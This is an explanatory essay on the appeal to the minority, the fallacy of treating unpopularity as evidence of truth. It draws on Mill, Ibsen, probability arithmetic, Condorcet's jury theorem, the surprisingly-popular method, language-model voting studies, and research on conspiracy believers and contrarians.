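# Appeal to the minority: treating unpopularity as a mark of truth

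## What the argument says and how to recognise it

The appeal to the minority is the argument that a view is more likely to be true because few people hold it. Logic teachers class it as a fallacy and have given it several names. Palomar College's *Appeal to Rugged Individualism* coined the label in its title, which alludes to the Marlboro Man, the solitary cowboy of the cigarette advertisements. It credits the philosopher Morris Engel with an earlier name, "Authority of the Select Few", from 1976. Advertisers, politicians and believers in a flat Earth use the argument. Critics also accuse people who worry about risks from AI of using it, along with the rationalist community, the people and institutions that grew up around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong.

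### Premises and conclusion

The RationalWiki article *Appeal to the minority* sets the argument out in roughly this form:

1. X is a minority view, and Y is the majority view.
2. Minority views are truer than majority views.
3. Therefore X is truer than Y.

People who argue this way usually state the first premise and the conclusion but leave out the second premise, which is the only link between the number of believers and the truth of the belief. When it is included, the conclusion follows, at least as a matter of probability, so the argument's strength depends on whether the second premise is true.

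That premise is hard to defend as a general rule. Suppose that 90 people in 100 give the same date for a battle, and that the other ten each give a different one. At most one of the ten dissenters is right. For the average dissenter to have a better chance than the majority, the majority's date would have to be right less than one time in eleven, and a person drawing one of the eleven dates from a hat could match that. Majorities may be that bad on some questions, but somebody has to show it for the question at hand. Even writers with some sympathy for dissenters do not claim it in general. Luke Muehlhauser (2014), in *Is My View Contrarian?*, quotes the economist Robin Hanson's admission that "on average, contrarian views are less accurate than standard views". (A contrarian view is one that departs from the prevailing view, rightly or wrongly.)

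The premise also has an odd consequence, as Palomar College points out. People argue to win others over, but if everyone adopted a position because it was unpopular, it would stop being unpopular and they would lose their reason for holding it. Fashion does work like this, since a style loses its appeal once too many people wear it, whereas a true statement stays true however many people accept it.

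The appeal to the minority reverses the better-known ad populum, the argument that a view is true because many people hold it. Scribbr's *What Is Ad Populum Fallacy?* gives the usual counterexample, the centuries-long belief that the Earth stood at the centre of the solar system. But the appeal to the minority is the weaker of the two arguments. Majority belief settles some matters outright, such as what a word means or who won an election. On other matters it can be evidence, because many people checking the same thing catch each other's mistakes. Palomar College's *Appeal to Popularity (Ad Populum)* gives the example of a company's books, which will contain few errors after a hundred accountants have checked them. Dedrick (2019), in *Is an Appeal to Popularity a Fallacy of Popularity?*, defends some appeals to popularity with Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows when a majority vote is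 more reliable than a single voter. No comparable general theorem supports the appeal to the minority.

### Common forms

In snob appeal, a speaker recommends a view or a product because an exclusive group holds or uses it. Scribbr's example is an invented car advertisement that invites the buyer to join an "exclusive circle" of Mercedes owners. Some textbooks use "snob appeal" as a name for the whole appeal to the minority, but the two can differ. Snob appeal relies on who the few are, and it can promote things that are neither true nor false, such as a soft drink or a car. The two overlap when the speaker is promoting an opinion, as in "only people who think for themselves can see this". If the few really are specialists, the speaker should say so and give their reasons, and their small number is then irrelevant.

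A second form compares the speaker to a vindicated dissenter: "They laughed at Galileo, and they laugh at me." *Appeal To Popularity*, a page on the wiki TV Tropes, records the nickname "Galileo gambit". In Palomar College's version, the Flat Earth Society claims kinship with Copernicus, but someone who thinks the Earth is a cube could make the same claim. Galileo's case rested on what he saw through a telescope, including Jupiter's moons and later the phases of Venus, and not on the ridicule he shares with the speaker. The comparison also misleads because people remember the dissenters who were vindicated and have mostly forgotten those who were laughed at and were wrong.

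Another form of the argument is "they reject it, so they must be hiding something". A questioner on the fallacy website Logically Fallacious, in *Is there an "appeal to minority?*, describes a version in which conspirators are covering up the truth so that the majority will not believe it, and anyone who doubts the conspiracy is naive. This explains the view's unpopularity as the result of a cover-up, but most people also reject claims that are simply false, so the rejection cannot by itself show a cover-up. Real cover-ups do happen, and documents and witnesses expose them. If a believer counts each new sceptic as one more dupe, no amount of disagreement can count against the belief.

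### Being true, paying well and being useful

Investors often praise unpopular opinions, with good reason, but their claim is about returns. A share's price already reflects what most buyers think of it, so a person who agrees with them can expect an average return. In *I Beg to Differ*, a memo from the investment firm Oaktree, Howard Marks concludes that above-average results require an investor to differ from the consensus and be right. He warns against reflexively doing the opposite of the crowd, because the crowd isn't wrong reliably enough for that to work.

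A view can be worth betting on even if it is almost certainly false. In *Black Swan Farming*, Graham (2012) holds that the best startup ideas look bad at first, but that "the vast majority of ideas that seem bad are bad". One winner that returns 10,000 times the stake would pay for a thousand failures and leave the investor with about ten times the total invested. An investor who reasons this way funds each company expecting it to fail.

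The high payoff also doesn't make unpopular bets good on average. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, analysed 6.4 million horse starts in American races from 1992 to 2001. Bets on horses at odds of 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61 percent of the money staked, bets on horses picked at random lost 23 percent, and bets on the favourite lost 5.5 percent. At odds of exactly 100 to 1, a loss of 61 percent means the horse wins about once in 260 races, when it would need to win once in 101 for the bettor to break even. Although few people back such horses, they still attract more bets than their chances of winning justify.

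The record of online prediction markets is less clear. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) studied Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay one dollar if a stated event happens. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar when the researchers pooled all the money, although the margin of error includes zero. The loss was 6.3 cents when they gave each contract equal weight, and it became a gain of 4.1 cents when they first grouped related contracts by event. Even with that gain, a contract bought at 8 cents pays out only about 8.3 times in 100, so the buyer is usually betting on something that will not happen. The bet is profitable on average because the buyer gets a dollar for 8 cents when the event does happen, a return of 1,150 percent.

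Dissent can also be useful to a group whether or not the dissenter is right. John Stuart Mill makes the classic case for this in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He argues that a society should never silence an opinion, even if only one person holds it. The opinion may be true. If it is false, people who have to answer it understand their own view better, and without such challenges they come to hold even a true belief as "a dead dogma, not a living truth". Mill thinks that, most often, each side is partly right.

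Mill's example is Rousseau, who attacked civilisation in the eighteenth century, when it was widely admired. Mill thought the current opinions were nearer the truth than Rousseau's and contained much less error, but he valued Rousseau's doctrine because it held some truths they lacked, such as the worth of a simple life. He also wrote that on the great open questions of politics the minority opinion is the one to encourage, because it represents interests that people are neglecting at the time. This is close to the appeal to the minority but differs from it, because a view may contain something the majority has missed and still be further from the truth as a whole. Mill also expected the number of undisputed doctrines to grow as mankind improved, which would make no sense if wide acceptance were a sign of error.

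### "The minority is always in the right"

Dr. Stockmann, the hero of Ibsen's 1882 play *An Enemy of the People*, states the argument plainly. He is medical officer of a town's public baths and suspects that the water is contaminated. Clinical tests prove him right, according to a plot summary on the study site eVidyarthi (2025). The townspeople do not want to hear this. At a public meeting, Stockmann drops the subject of the water and announces a larger discovery, that the majority "never has right on its side" and "the minority is always in the right".

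Stockmann gives two arguments for this. The first is that the stupid outnumber the clever everywhere, so the majority must be wrong. At most, it follows that a view held only by the clever is a minority view. Fools can hold minority views too. For example, the only man who doesn't vote to declare Stockmann an enemy of the people at the end of the meeting is drunk. Stockmann's second argument is that a truth lasts about twenty years at most, and the majority accepts it only when it is worn out. That may be true of moral and political ideals, but not of the baths, where the water would be just as foul once the whole town believed it was.

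Ibsen partly agreed with his hero, Stockmann. William Archer's introduction to *The collected works of Henrik Ibsen, Vol. 08* (1907) quotes a letter of January 1882 to the critic George Brandes in which Ibsen makes the same claim in his own voice. He adds that he means the minority who are ahead of the majority, not the "stagnationists" whom it has left behind. Stockmann makes the same exception in his speech. The exception undermines the argument because both groups are small, and one must already know who is right to tell which group is ahead.

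### Unpopular with whom?

Calling a view unpopular means nothing until the speaker names the reference population, the group in which the view is unpopular. Stockmann was alone in a room full of townspeople, but he was not in the minority among people who had tested the water. Mill noticed how readily people skip this step. He observed that "the world" on whose judgment a man relies is usually only "his party, his sect, his church, his class of society", and that accident decides which of these worlds he trusts. In Mill's example, a Londoner who belongs to the Church of England would have followed Buddha or Confucius just as readily if he had grown up in Peking.

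Muehlhauser illustrates the problem with his own atheism. He puts the share of atheists among all people at 2 percent, but the 2009 PhilPapers survey found that 72.8 percent of philosophers were atheists and 14.6 percent were theists. Surveys of physicists and astronomers found 77.9 percent disbelievers in 1997 and 71 percent in 2009. Yet if the relevant experts are scholars who specialise in arguments about whether a god exists, atheism is probably a minority view again, since theologians and religious philosophers dominate that field. Muehlhauser infers this last point and cites no survey for it.

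He thinks the specialists agree because few people without religious belief would spend a career on such arguments. Most of those who do were believers before they knew the arguments, so their agreement reflects who enters the field and is little evidence of how the arguments would affect an open-minded person. He sees a warning sign in the fact that most scholars who specialise in Allah's existence believe that Allah is the one true God, and most who specialise in Yahweh's existence believe the same of Yahweh. A believer could raise the same suspicion about the physicists if unbelievers are more likely to take up physics.

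So a person can present the same belief as lonely dissent by citing the 2 percent, or as learned opinion by citing the 72.8 percent. Muehlhauser concedes that choosing between populations gets "pretty ad-hoc". He looks for a fairly obvious and reasonably trustworthy group of experts and compares his view with theirs. Where no such group exists, as he suspects is the case for the long-run effects of AI, he stays uncertain about whether his view is contrarian. Holden Karnofsky, whom he quotes, prefers to look for worrying patterns. One is that most people who have studied a subject longer than you, and who otherwise seem to think as you do, believe you are wrong. Disagreement is less worrying when it comes from people in a field with a bad track record.

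Some disagreements are about values rather than facts. Muehlhauser describes his commitment to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the money and time available, as mostly a contrarian value rather than a contrarian view. Many practical proposals involve both. "We should give far more to distant strangers" depends partly on what a donation achieves, a factual question on which experts may disagree, and partly on how much strangers should count compared with one's neighbours. Someone can have an unusual view of how much strangers count while agreeing with everyone else about what donations achieve, and it would be a mistake to treat that person as having outguessed the experts.

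### A test

A reader can recognise the argument by removing the statement about how few people agree and checking whether any reason remains. Removing the laughter from "they laughed at Galileo, and they laugh at me" leaves only the speaker's confidence, but Stockmann would still have his test results without the hostile crowd. The same test works on appeals to a majority. When opponents of relativity published a collection called *One Hundred Authors Against Einstein*, Einstein is supposed to have replied that one author would have been enough if he were wrong.

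The test needs care with bets and investments, where a lack of buyers helps explain a low price. Sometimes the deletion leaves a claim about the majority, for instance that they have never seen the evidence or would lose their jobs for accepting it. Such a claim is a reason that a listener can check. How much it supports the unpopular view depends on how often the same people, in the same position, would also reject a false view.

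## Working out whether unpopularity counts for or against a view

Unpopularity supports a claim only if true claims are more likely than false ones to be unpopular in the population being considered. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the ratio for unpopularity is above 1, unpopularity makes the claim more likely to be true. If it is below 1, unpopularity makes the claim less likely to be true, and if it is 1, unpopularity makes no difference.

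### One hundred claims

Suppose that 10 of 100 claims are true, and that the public accepts 7 of the true claims and 9 of the false ones. Only 7 of the 16 popular claims are true (44 percent), so a critic could correctly say that most of what the public believes is false. But only 3 of the 84 unpopular claims are true (3.6 percent). A true claim had a 30 percent chance of being unpopular and a false claim had a 90 percent chance, so unpopularity counts against a claim here, with a likelihood ratio of one third.

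A dissenter who lists popular errors hasn't yet shown anything about unpopular ideas, because the list leaves out the 81 false claims that the public was right to reject.

Acceptance may also have nothing to do with truth. If 10 of the original hundred claims are true and the public accepts one claim in five whatever its merits, it will accept 2 of the true claims and 18 of the false ones. Of the 80 unpopular claims that remain, 8 are true, which is the same 10 percent as in the original hundred. Public opinion this unreliable doesn't support unpopular views, because rejection tells us no more about whether a claim is true than acceptance does.

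The appeal to the minority can work only if true claims are more likely than false ones to be unpopular. If 8 of the 10 true claims and 45 of the 90 false ones are unpopular, then 15 percent of the unpopular claims are true, compared with 4 percent of the popular ones. Unpopularity is then evidence of truth, with a likelihood ratio of 1.6, but an unpopular claim is still false about 85 percent of the time. The ratio would have to be above 9 to make an unpopular claim more likely true than false. Even if the public rejected all 10 true claims, the ratio would exceed 9 only if the public also accepted more than 80 of the 90 false ones.

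Cases where truth hinders acceptance are rarer than they look. Dr. Stockmann's neighbours rejected his report because closing the baths would have cost them money, but they would have been just as angry if his tests had been mistaken. Their hostility was about equally likely whether the report was right or wrong, so the ratio is close to 1. The threatened loss explains why a true report was unpopular, but the hostility is not a reason to believe the report. A better candidate for such a case is a company that ignores baseless accusations but spends heavily to discredit an accurate one that could ruin it.

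A commenter on *Is My View Contrarian?* argues that standard beliefs are more likely to be correct only when their correctness helped to make them standard. Classical physics meets this condition, since engineers and experimenters would have noticed a bad model and replaced it. The commenter thinks patriotism does not, because people who voice doubts about it lose status. Another commenter replies that people also disagree about why a belief became standard. Anyone who dismisses a majority because "they only believe it for status" may have taken up a second minority view that also needs defending.

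### Majorities that do worse than their members

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, concerns a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote. The voters judge independently, and in the simplest version each has the same chance of being right. If that chance is above one half, the majority is more reliable than a single voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. Dedrick works through a case with three voters who are each right two times in three. All three are right about 30 percent of the time. Exactly two can be right in three ways, each with a probability of about 15 percent, so the majority is right just under 75 percent of the time.

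If each voter's chance of being right is below one half, the same arithmetic makes the majority less likely to be right than a single voter. Among 101 voters who are each right 45 percent of the time, about 45 will vote correctly in an average poll, but a correct majority needs 51. That happens only about 16 percent of the time, so one voter chosen at random is nearly three times as likely to be right as the majority.

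Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) found something similar in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* when they asked art professionals, mostly gallery managers, to estimate the prices of twentieth-century artworks. For a piece worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 percent chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10 percent of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare and guessed low when they did not recognise a piece, so a majority vote counted the same assumption once for every voter.

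This is about the most favorable case for a dissenter. On a yes-or-no question, if the majority is right 16 percent of the time, the minority is right the other 84 percent. A lopsided vote makes the minority even more likely to be right. If the two answers were equally likely beforehand, a vote of 51 to 50 among these voters gives the majority a 45 percent chance of being right, and a vote of 60 to 41 gives it about a 2 percent chance.

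But the dissenter first needs a reason to think that the voters do worse than chance on this particular question. Ignorance isn't enough, because people who know nothing and guess are right half the time. Dedrick advises assuming that a group does better than chance unless something about the claim suggests otherwise. He mentions a survey in which 61 percent of 26,492 people in 24 countries said that intelligent alien civilisations exist. He gives that majority no weight because it is unclear what evidence anyone has. It doesn't follow that the doubters are right. Voters do worse than chance only if they share something that misleads them, as the art professionals did.

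The argument also works only if the question has just two possible answers. Otherwise the dissenters split the remaining probability, like the ten who each gave a different date for the battle. If the standard account of some event has a 16 percent chance of being right and twelve rivals share the other 84 percent equally, each rival has only a 7 percent chance. It would make sense to bet against the standard account, but not to bet on any particular rival. Contrarians who have made a decent case that the standard account is wrong often go on as if they had proved their own theory.

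### When believers copy one another

The theorem assumes that voters make up their minds independently, which real people often don't do. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call this assumption "notoriously violated". From premises they consider defensible, they prove a replacement theorem in which large crowds are fallible but still do better than small groups. Dedrick argues that the followers of an opinion leader, however many, may count as a single voter.

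Suppose that a rumour is as likely to be true as false until it appears in a newspaper that is right 70 percent of the time on questions of this kind. If 10,000 people believe the rumour because they all read it there, their agreement is no stronger evidence than the newspaper report alone, but the rumour still has a 70 percent chance of being true. Showing that people did not form a belief independently makes their numbers much weaker evidence for it, but does not provide evidence against it.

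The same discount applies to dissenters, so a hundred people who took their view from one book also count once. But if three people have each checked the rumour separately, and each is right 70 percent of the time, their joint denial outweighs the newspaper. The odds in their favour are (7/3)³ divided by 7/3, or 49 to 9, a probability of about 84 percent. Three people can therefore be a better guide than 10,000, because they have made three checks against one. Their advantage would be the same if a million others came to agree with them by hearsay.

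### Hanson's two objections

Robin Hanson's remark that contrarian views are on average less accurate comes from *Contrarian Excuses*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He offers no figures, but the first version of the 100 claims shows how the remark can be true even when most popular beliefs are false. He thinks honest contrarians should admit that a neutral outsider will at first give their view a lower probability than the standard one, though perhaps one high enough to justify a closer look. To gain more credence, they should point to strong outside indicators, which are facts that an outsider can observe and that correlate with contrarians being right. A published record of successful predictions might be one.

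Hanson lists the excuses that contrarians prefer. One is that the standard experts are biased, but he replies that contrarians have at least as many plausible biases. Another is that few people who have studied the view in detail reject it. Advocates have more patience for their material than critics do, so most people who read all of it will usually be advocates. If some critics do read it and remain unconvinced, the advocates can write more, or complain that the critics know too little mathematics or sociology, thereby choosing whose opinions count after seeing what those opinions are.

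Hanson's other objection, in *You May Be a Contrarian, but That Doesn't Necessarily Make You Correct*, concerns motives. He agrees that conventional wisdom contains many mistakes where people have little reason to be accurate, but their weak incentives favor your view only if you have "a substantially higher tendency to choose accuracy than they do". A columnist may be right that academics advance by publishing rather than by being correct, but the columnist's own income depends on attracting readers. In the example of the 100 claims, if the public goes from caring somewhat about truth to not caring at all, an unpopular claim's chance of being true rises only from 3.6 percent to 10 percent. Any further increase has to come from the dissenter's own evidence or greater care, and Hanson thinks contrarians tend to overestimate how careful they are.

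Hanson does describe a situation that favours contrarians. In *Best Case Contrarians*, he imagines a salmon that stops at the mouth of the river and urges the others to mate there instead of making the dangerous swim upstream. Weak swimmers are the most likely to give this speech, so the others have reason to be suspicious. But some salmon may give it because they have seen that the whole group is caught in a "conformity trap", where each follows a harmful custom because the rest do. Hanson's human examples include academics who use more mathematics than their subject needs because their colleagues expect it. Contrarians of this kind may be better at seeing when to leave without being better judges of truth in general. If the gain from success is large compared with the loss from failure, we should expect most of their attempts to fail.

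### The surprisingly popular answer

A vote records only what people believe. Prelec and colleagues also use what people know about one another. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how many others will give that answer. Then they choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted on average.

One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, probably because they knew it as a large and historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. The people who voted yes expected almost everyone to agree with them, while most of those who voted no expected to be outnumbered. Both groups therefore predicted a large yes vote. Yes did win a majority, but a smaller one than the average prediction. That made "no" the surprisingly popular answer, so the method's answer was "no", which was correct. When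 the researchers asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, yes won more votes than predicted, so the method gave the same answer as the majority, which was right.

Prelec and colleagues use a biased coin to explain why this works. There are two possible worlds. In the actual one, Philadelphia is not the capital and 60 percent of people vote yes; in the other, it is the capital and 90 percent vote yes. Everybody knows these percentages but not which world they are in, so they all predict a yes vote between 60 and 90 percent. If the two worlds seemed equally likely beforehand, a person who votes yes would think the second world more likely and predict 78 percent, while a person who votes no would predict 66 percent. The average prediction is about 73 percent, but only 60 percent vote yes, and from this shortfall we can infer that the answer is no. In the other world, 90 percent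 would vote yes, which is above everyone's prediction, so the answer would be yes. A plain majority vote would give yes in both worlds, so it can't be used to determine which one is actual.

Giving more weight to confident voters does not solve the problem. The researchers construct two idealised cases in which the votes and the confidence levels are identical and the correct answers are opposite. Only the predictions differ:

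| | Philadelphia model | Columbia model |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted vote for yes | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The team tested the method on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions for dermatologists to diagnose, and the artworks. Overall, the method made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48 percent on state capitals but only 14 percent on general knowledge. For 81 percent of the general-knowledge items, people predicted a vote between 40 and 60 percent, so their predictions gave the method little information.

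These reductions were measured on questions that majorities often get wrong. Every state-capital question named the state's largest city, which is a tempting answer but often the wrong one. For general knowledge, the researchers ran pilot tests and picked a set of questions on which the majority was wrong about half the time. The method would have fewer errors to remove on ordinary questions that most people get right.

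The mathematical guarantee also assumes ideal reasoners and a very large sample. It covers only the answer that best fits the evidence people have, so a crowd with misleading evidence can still produce a wrong answer. With more than two options, several answers may get more votes than predicted. An extended version of the method handles this, but it requires data on how predictions differ between groups of voters. People who have no idea what others think tend to predict an even split, which shifts the result back towards the majority answer. Someone who wants a particular answer to win can cheat by predicting a low vote for it.

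Prelec told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that, very roughly, "people who expect to be in the minority deserve some extra attention". But a believer in a flat Earth also expects to be in the minority, so that expectation alone isn't enough to count in a view's favor. If 2 percent of people said the Earth is flat, and people had predicted on average that 5 percent would, the surprisingly popular answer would be that it is round. This method favors a minority view only when it has more supporters than people predicted, and a dissenter can't know that without running the survey.

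### Minority answers from language models

Programmers often put the same question to a language model many times and keep the most common answer, so researchers can count how often the correct answer loses the vote. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, drew eight answers at a time from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on problems from a 2025 American mathematics competition. The most common answer was right 46 percent of the time, and at least one of the eight was right 61 percent of the time, so the correct answer was present but lost the vote in about 15 percent of cases. Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RESTRAIN*, found that the most common answer was much less reliable when few of the samples agreed on it, so a minority answer has a better chance of being right when the vote is scattered than when nearly every sample is against it. Ma and Zhang (2026),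 in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, took 16 answers per question from three models and found that when the vote was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the 16 only 43 percent of the time.

Condorcet's reversal also occurs here. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared single answers with votes among 64 answers on difficult multiple-choice science questions. Voting made one small model less accurate on 56.6 percent of the questions, because a wrong answer that the model already favours is more likely to win a vote. Its average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent, because the gains on some other questions were large. A model's errors are also not random. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two models with their step-by-step reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning made the models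 more accurate, but in all ten comparisons it also made two wrong answers to the same question more likely to match.

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) adapted the surprisingly popular method to votes among different language models, using the statistical links between the models' answers in place of predictions. They concluded that the method does no better than majority voting there, which they attribute to the models having much less of the shared bias that it corrects in human crowds.

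## What an unpopular opinion reveals about the person who holds it

People often guess that someone holds an unpopular opinion only because it makes that person feel special. Psychologists have tested this guess, mostly on believers in conspiracy theories. They measure a person's need for uniqueness, the wish to be different from others, by asking how strongly the person agrees with statements such as "being distinctive is extremely important to me".

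### The wish to be different

Imhoff and Lamberty (2017), in *Too special to be duped*, invented a conspiracy theory so that none of their participants could have heard it before. In the story, a retired engineer has found that smoke detectors, which German law requires in homes, give off a "hypersound" that causes nausea and depression. The manufacturer and the government know this and do nothing. The researchers described the theory to 290 Americans. They told half that 81 percent of Germans believed it and the other half that 81 percent doubted it, according to Oxenham (2017), in *Believing widely doubted conspiracy theories satisfies some people's need to feel special*.

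On average, this information made no difference. But people who already tended to accept conspiracy theories believed this one more if they had heard that most Germans doubted it. In Knowing Neurons' *Want to Feel Unique?*, Imhoff calls the effect relatively small and attributes it to the appeal of exclusive knowledge. A quarter of the participants still believed the theory after the researchers admitted making it up, and these participants tended to have a higher need for uniqueness.

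The effect appeared in people who were prone to conspiracy theories, and they may like a minority view for reasons other than a wish to feel special. Someone who expects governments to deceive the public may be making the "they reject it, so they must be hiding something" argument.

A French team independently tested the same idea in *I Know Things They Don't Know!* (Lantian, Muller and colleagues, 2017). In their survey of 190 people in France, stronger believers in conspiracy theories were more likely to think they had information hidden from the public (a correlation of 0.46). Among 208 Americans, the correlation between need for uniqueness and conspiracy belief was only 0.17.

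The team then tried to change how much people wanted to be different. They asked 143 students to write about the importance of either individuality or conformity, and then to read a made-up article about a coach crash in Moldova that killed eight opposition politicians. Those who had written about individuality were slightly more inclined to suspect a plot, scoring 4.97 on a nine-point scale against 4.52 for the others. A second experiment, with 375 people and a different exercise, gave scores of 5.32 and 4.97. The difference was statistically significant only when the two experiments were combined. But the exercise in the second experiment barely changed people's answers on the uniqueness questionnaire, so it is unclear what caused the difference.

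Lantian and colleagues pooled the relevant studies from both teams and found a correlation of 0.20. At that size, about 56 percent of people with an above-average need for uniqueness would also have an above-average belief in conspiracy theories, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated. You can therefore infer very little about whether someone wants to be unusual from the fact that they believe a conspiracy theory.

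Even this weak link may be an overestimate. In *Reasons to Believe* (2024), Biddlestone, Green and colleagues reviewed 279 studies of the motives behind conspiracy beliefs. The average correlation between these beliefs and the need for uniqueness was 0.18, but it fell to 0.01 when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The corrected figure's margin of error runs from −0.15 to 0.17, so there may be no link, or one almost as strong as the uncorrected average.

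If conspiracy believers disliked majority opinion as such, they should also resist it on ordinary subjects. *Conspiracy beliefs and majority influence* (Pummerer, Fock and colleagues, 2025) tested this in five experiments with 1,669 people. The researchers told participants what a majority or a minority thought about an unrelated matter, such as whether to build a tunnel, and then asked for their own opinion. Conspiracy believers showed no sign of being less influenced by the majority than other people were.

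### Believers who think they are in the majority

The uniqueness explanation also assumes that believers know their views are unpopular. In *Overconfidently conspiratorial*, Pennycook, Binnendyk and Rand (2025) found that people who believe conspiracy theories mostly don't know this. Across eight studies, the researchers asked 4,181 American adults whether they believed various conspiracy theories and how many others agreed with them. A majority of participants believed the conspiracy claim in only 12 percent of cases, but believers thought they were in the majority 93 percent of the time. Believers still overestimated agreement when asked about supporters of the opposing political party.

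False consensus is the tendency to overestimate how many other people share one's views. In *Conspiracy believers tend to overrate their cognitive abilities*, Pennycook told Dolan (2025) that it extended even to people who thought scientists were hiding the truth about a flat Earth. He said the results contradict the usual picture of conspiracy believers as people who know how unusual their views are and enjoy it.

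Pennycook and his colleagues think overconfidence explains belief in conspiracy theories better than need for uniqueness does. They showed people images that were almost impossible to make out, asked what the images showed, and then asked how well the participants thought they had done. Success was mostly luck, so anyone who reported doing well was probably overconfident in general. These people were more likely to believe conspiracy theories. When the researchers analyzed all their measures together, overconfidence on this task still predicted conspiracy belief, but need for uniqueness did not.

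These findings are compatible with the smoke-detector experiment, because Imhoff and Lamberty told participants how popular the theory was, whereas Pennycook's team asked theirs to guess. Some people may like a theory more when they hear that few others believe it, but most believers apparently don't see their own theories as unpopular. However, the participants in the overconfidence studies came from online survey sites, and the most committed believers may not sign up for university research. Some of those believers may fit Imhoff's picture of the conspiracy theorist who sneers at the "sleeping sheep".

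Holding a fringe view doesn't show that someone is appealing to the minority. A believer who thinks that most people agree can't be treating unpopularity as a reason, and may be appealing to popularity instead. Even people who know they are outnumbered may have other reasons, like those who correctly said that Philadelphia is not the capital of Pennsylvania. One could test this by asking the believer how many people agree, and then whether a different number would change their mind.

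If someone holds an opinion out of vanity, because it is unpopular, they would hold it whether it was true or false, so their belief is no evidence either way. Any documents or test results they produce are still worth checking.

### Meta-contrarians

Wanting to stand out can also lead a person back to a popular opinion. Scott Alexander (2010), a blogger in the rationalist community, uses an example about money in *Intellectual Hipsters and Meta-Contrarianism*. The newly rich buy flashy things to distinguish themselves from the poor. People from old wealthy families avoid flashy things to distinguish themselves from the newly rich, and so end up looking more like everyone else. Alexander thinks clever people do something similar with opinions.

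His account has three steps. A naive person holds the obvious view. A contrarian notices a subtler point against it and adopts the opposite view, partly because doing so looks intelligent. A meta-contrarian then rejects the contrarian's view to stand apart from contrarians. For example, any child can say that death is bad. A cleverer person points out that death limits overpopulation and gives people a reason to get things done, and may end up calling it good. The meta-contrarian goes back to saying that death is bad.

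On climate change, the naive view is that industrial production is good. The contrarian sees that it does serious harm by causing global warming. The meta-contrarian decides that the warming is exaggerated, natural, or not happening at all. Alexander sides with the meta-contrarian about death and with the contrarian about the climate. He warns that we can't judge whether a statement is true from "its position in a signaling game", since otherwise we could find out whether the planet is warming by studying human psychology.

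These examples also show that whether an opinion is unpopular depends on the group it is compared with. Almost everyone thinks death is bad, so the meta-contrarian is in a huge majority and feels like a dissenter only among friends who have been praising death's benefits. Alexander suspects, based only on introspection, that contrarians often still feel like contrarians after their view has become the norm. If so, they underestimate how many people agree with them, while Pennycook's conspiracy believers overestimate it.

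He doesn't have much evidence for the rest of the theory either, only a list of examples and his impression that climate sceptics are more common among technically minded atheists and libertarians than among college professors. Meta-contrarians are also hard to identify from the outside, because a person who wants to look clever may say the same thing as a person who has found a real mistake in the contrarian's argument.

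The theory is more useful for checking one's own opinions. If people really enjoy arguing for a view that contradicts the fashionable contrarian one, Alexander advises them to be especially suspicious of it. He doesn't tell them to drop the view, which he says would just be meta-meta-contrarianism.

### The contrarian cluster

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, suggested in *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* (2009) that if contrarian opinions come partly from a person's character, one such opinion should help predict others. He guessed that someone who thinks explosives brought down the World Trade Center is more likely than average to believe in homeopathy, because some people are generally more willing to disagree with prevailing views. He called these people, and the beliefs they share, the contrarian cluster.

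Yudkowsky had no experiment to cite, but later work on conspiracy theories fits his hypothesis. Oxenham reports that when Imhoff and Lamberty asked 238 Americans about 99 conspiracy theories, people who believed one were more likely to believe others. This can happen even when the theories contradict each other. Imhoff mentions that people who think Osama bin Laden was dead before American forces raided his house are also more likely to find it plausible that he is still alive. These results cover only conspiracy theories, though, and Yudkowsky's hypothesis was about contrarian views of every kind.

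Yudkowsky also thought that some people hold contrarian views because they reason well. His example is the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which says that every possible outcome of a measurement happens, each in its own branch of reality. One person might accept it after learning the physics and thinking carefully about which theory is simpler. Another might accept it because it would be cool if there were a world where Jesus is Batman. He would expect the careful person to be an atheist and the other to be more open to homeopathy. He used the term "correct contrarian cluster" for people who dissent because they reason well and therefore tend to be right.

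Yudkowsky says that most majority beliefs are correct, and that he would rather examine the arguments for a view than the people who hold it. But when the arguments are too hard to judge, he thinks it would help to know what the correct contrarians believe. This isn't an appeal to the minority, because he doesn't treat unpopularity as a sign of truth.

He proposed finding them with a poll. The pollster would give roughly ten thousand educated people a long list of contrarian views, ask which ones they accept, and look for patterns in the answers. The list would include a few anchors, which are views the pollster is already sure are right. Yudkowsky suggested atheism, the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, and the rejection of philosophical zombies, which are imaginary beings physically identical to humans but with no conscious experience. If people who accepted all three were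 also much more likely than other contrarians to believe in cold fusion, he would look into cold fusion more seriously.

Screening dissenters with anchor questions looks promising if the questions are good. Suppose that out of 1,000 dissenters, 100 are careful thinkers and 900 disagree out of habit. Careful dissenters answer any anchor question correctly 90 percent of the time, and habitual dissenters 40 percent of the time. The table shows who would remain if the pollster kept only people whose answers matched the pollster's.

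| Anchors | Careful people left | Habitual dissenters left | Share who are careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One | 90 | 360 | 20% |
| Three independent | 73 | 58 | 56% |
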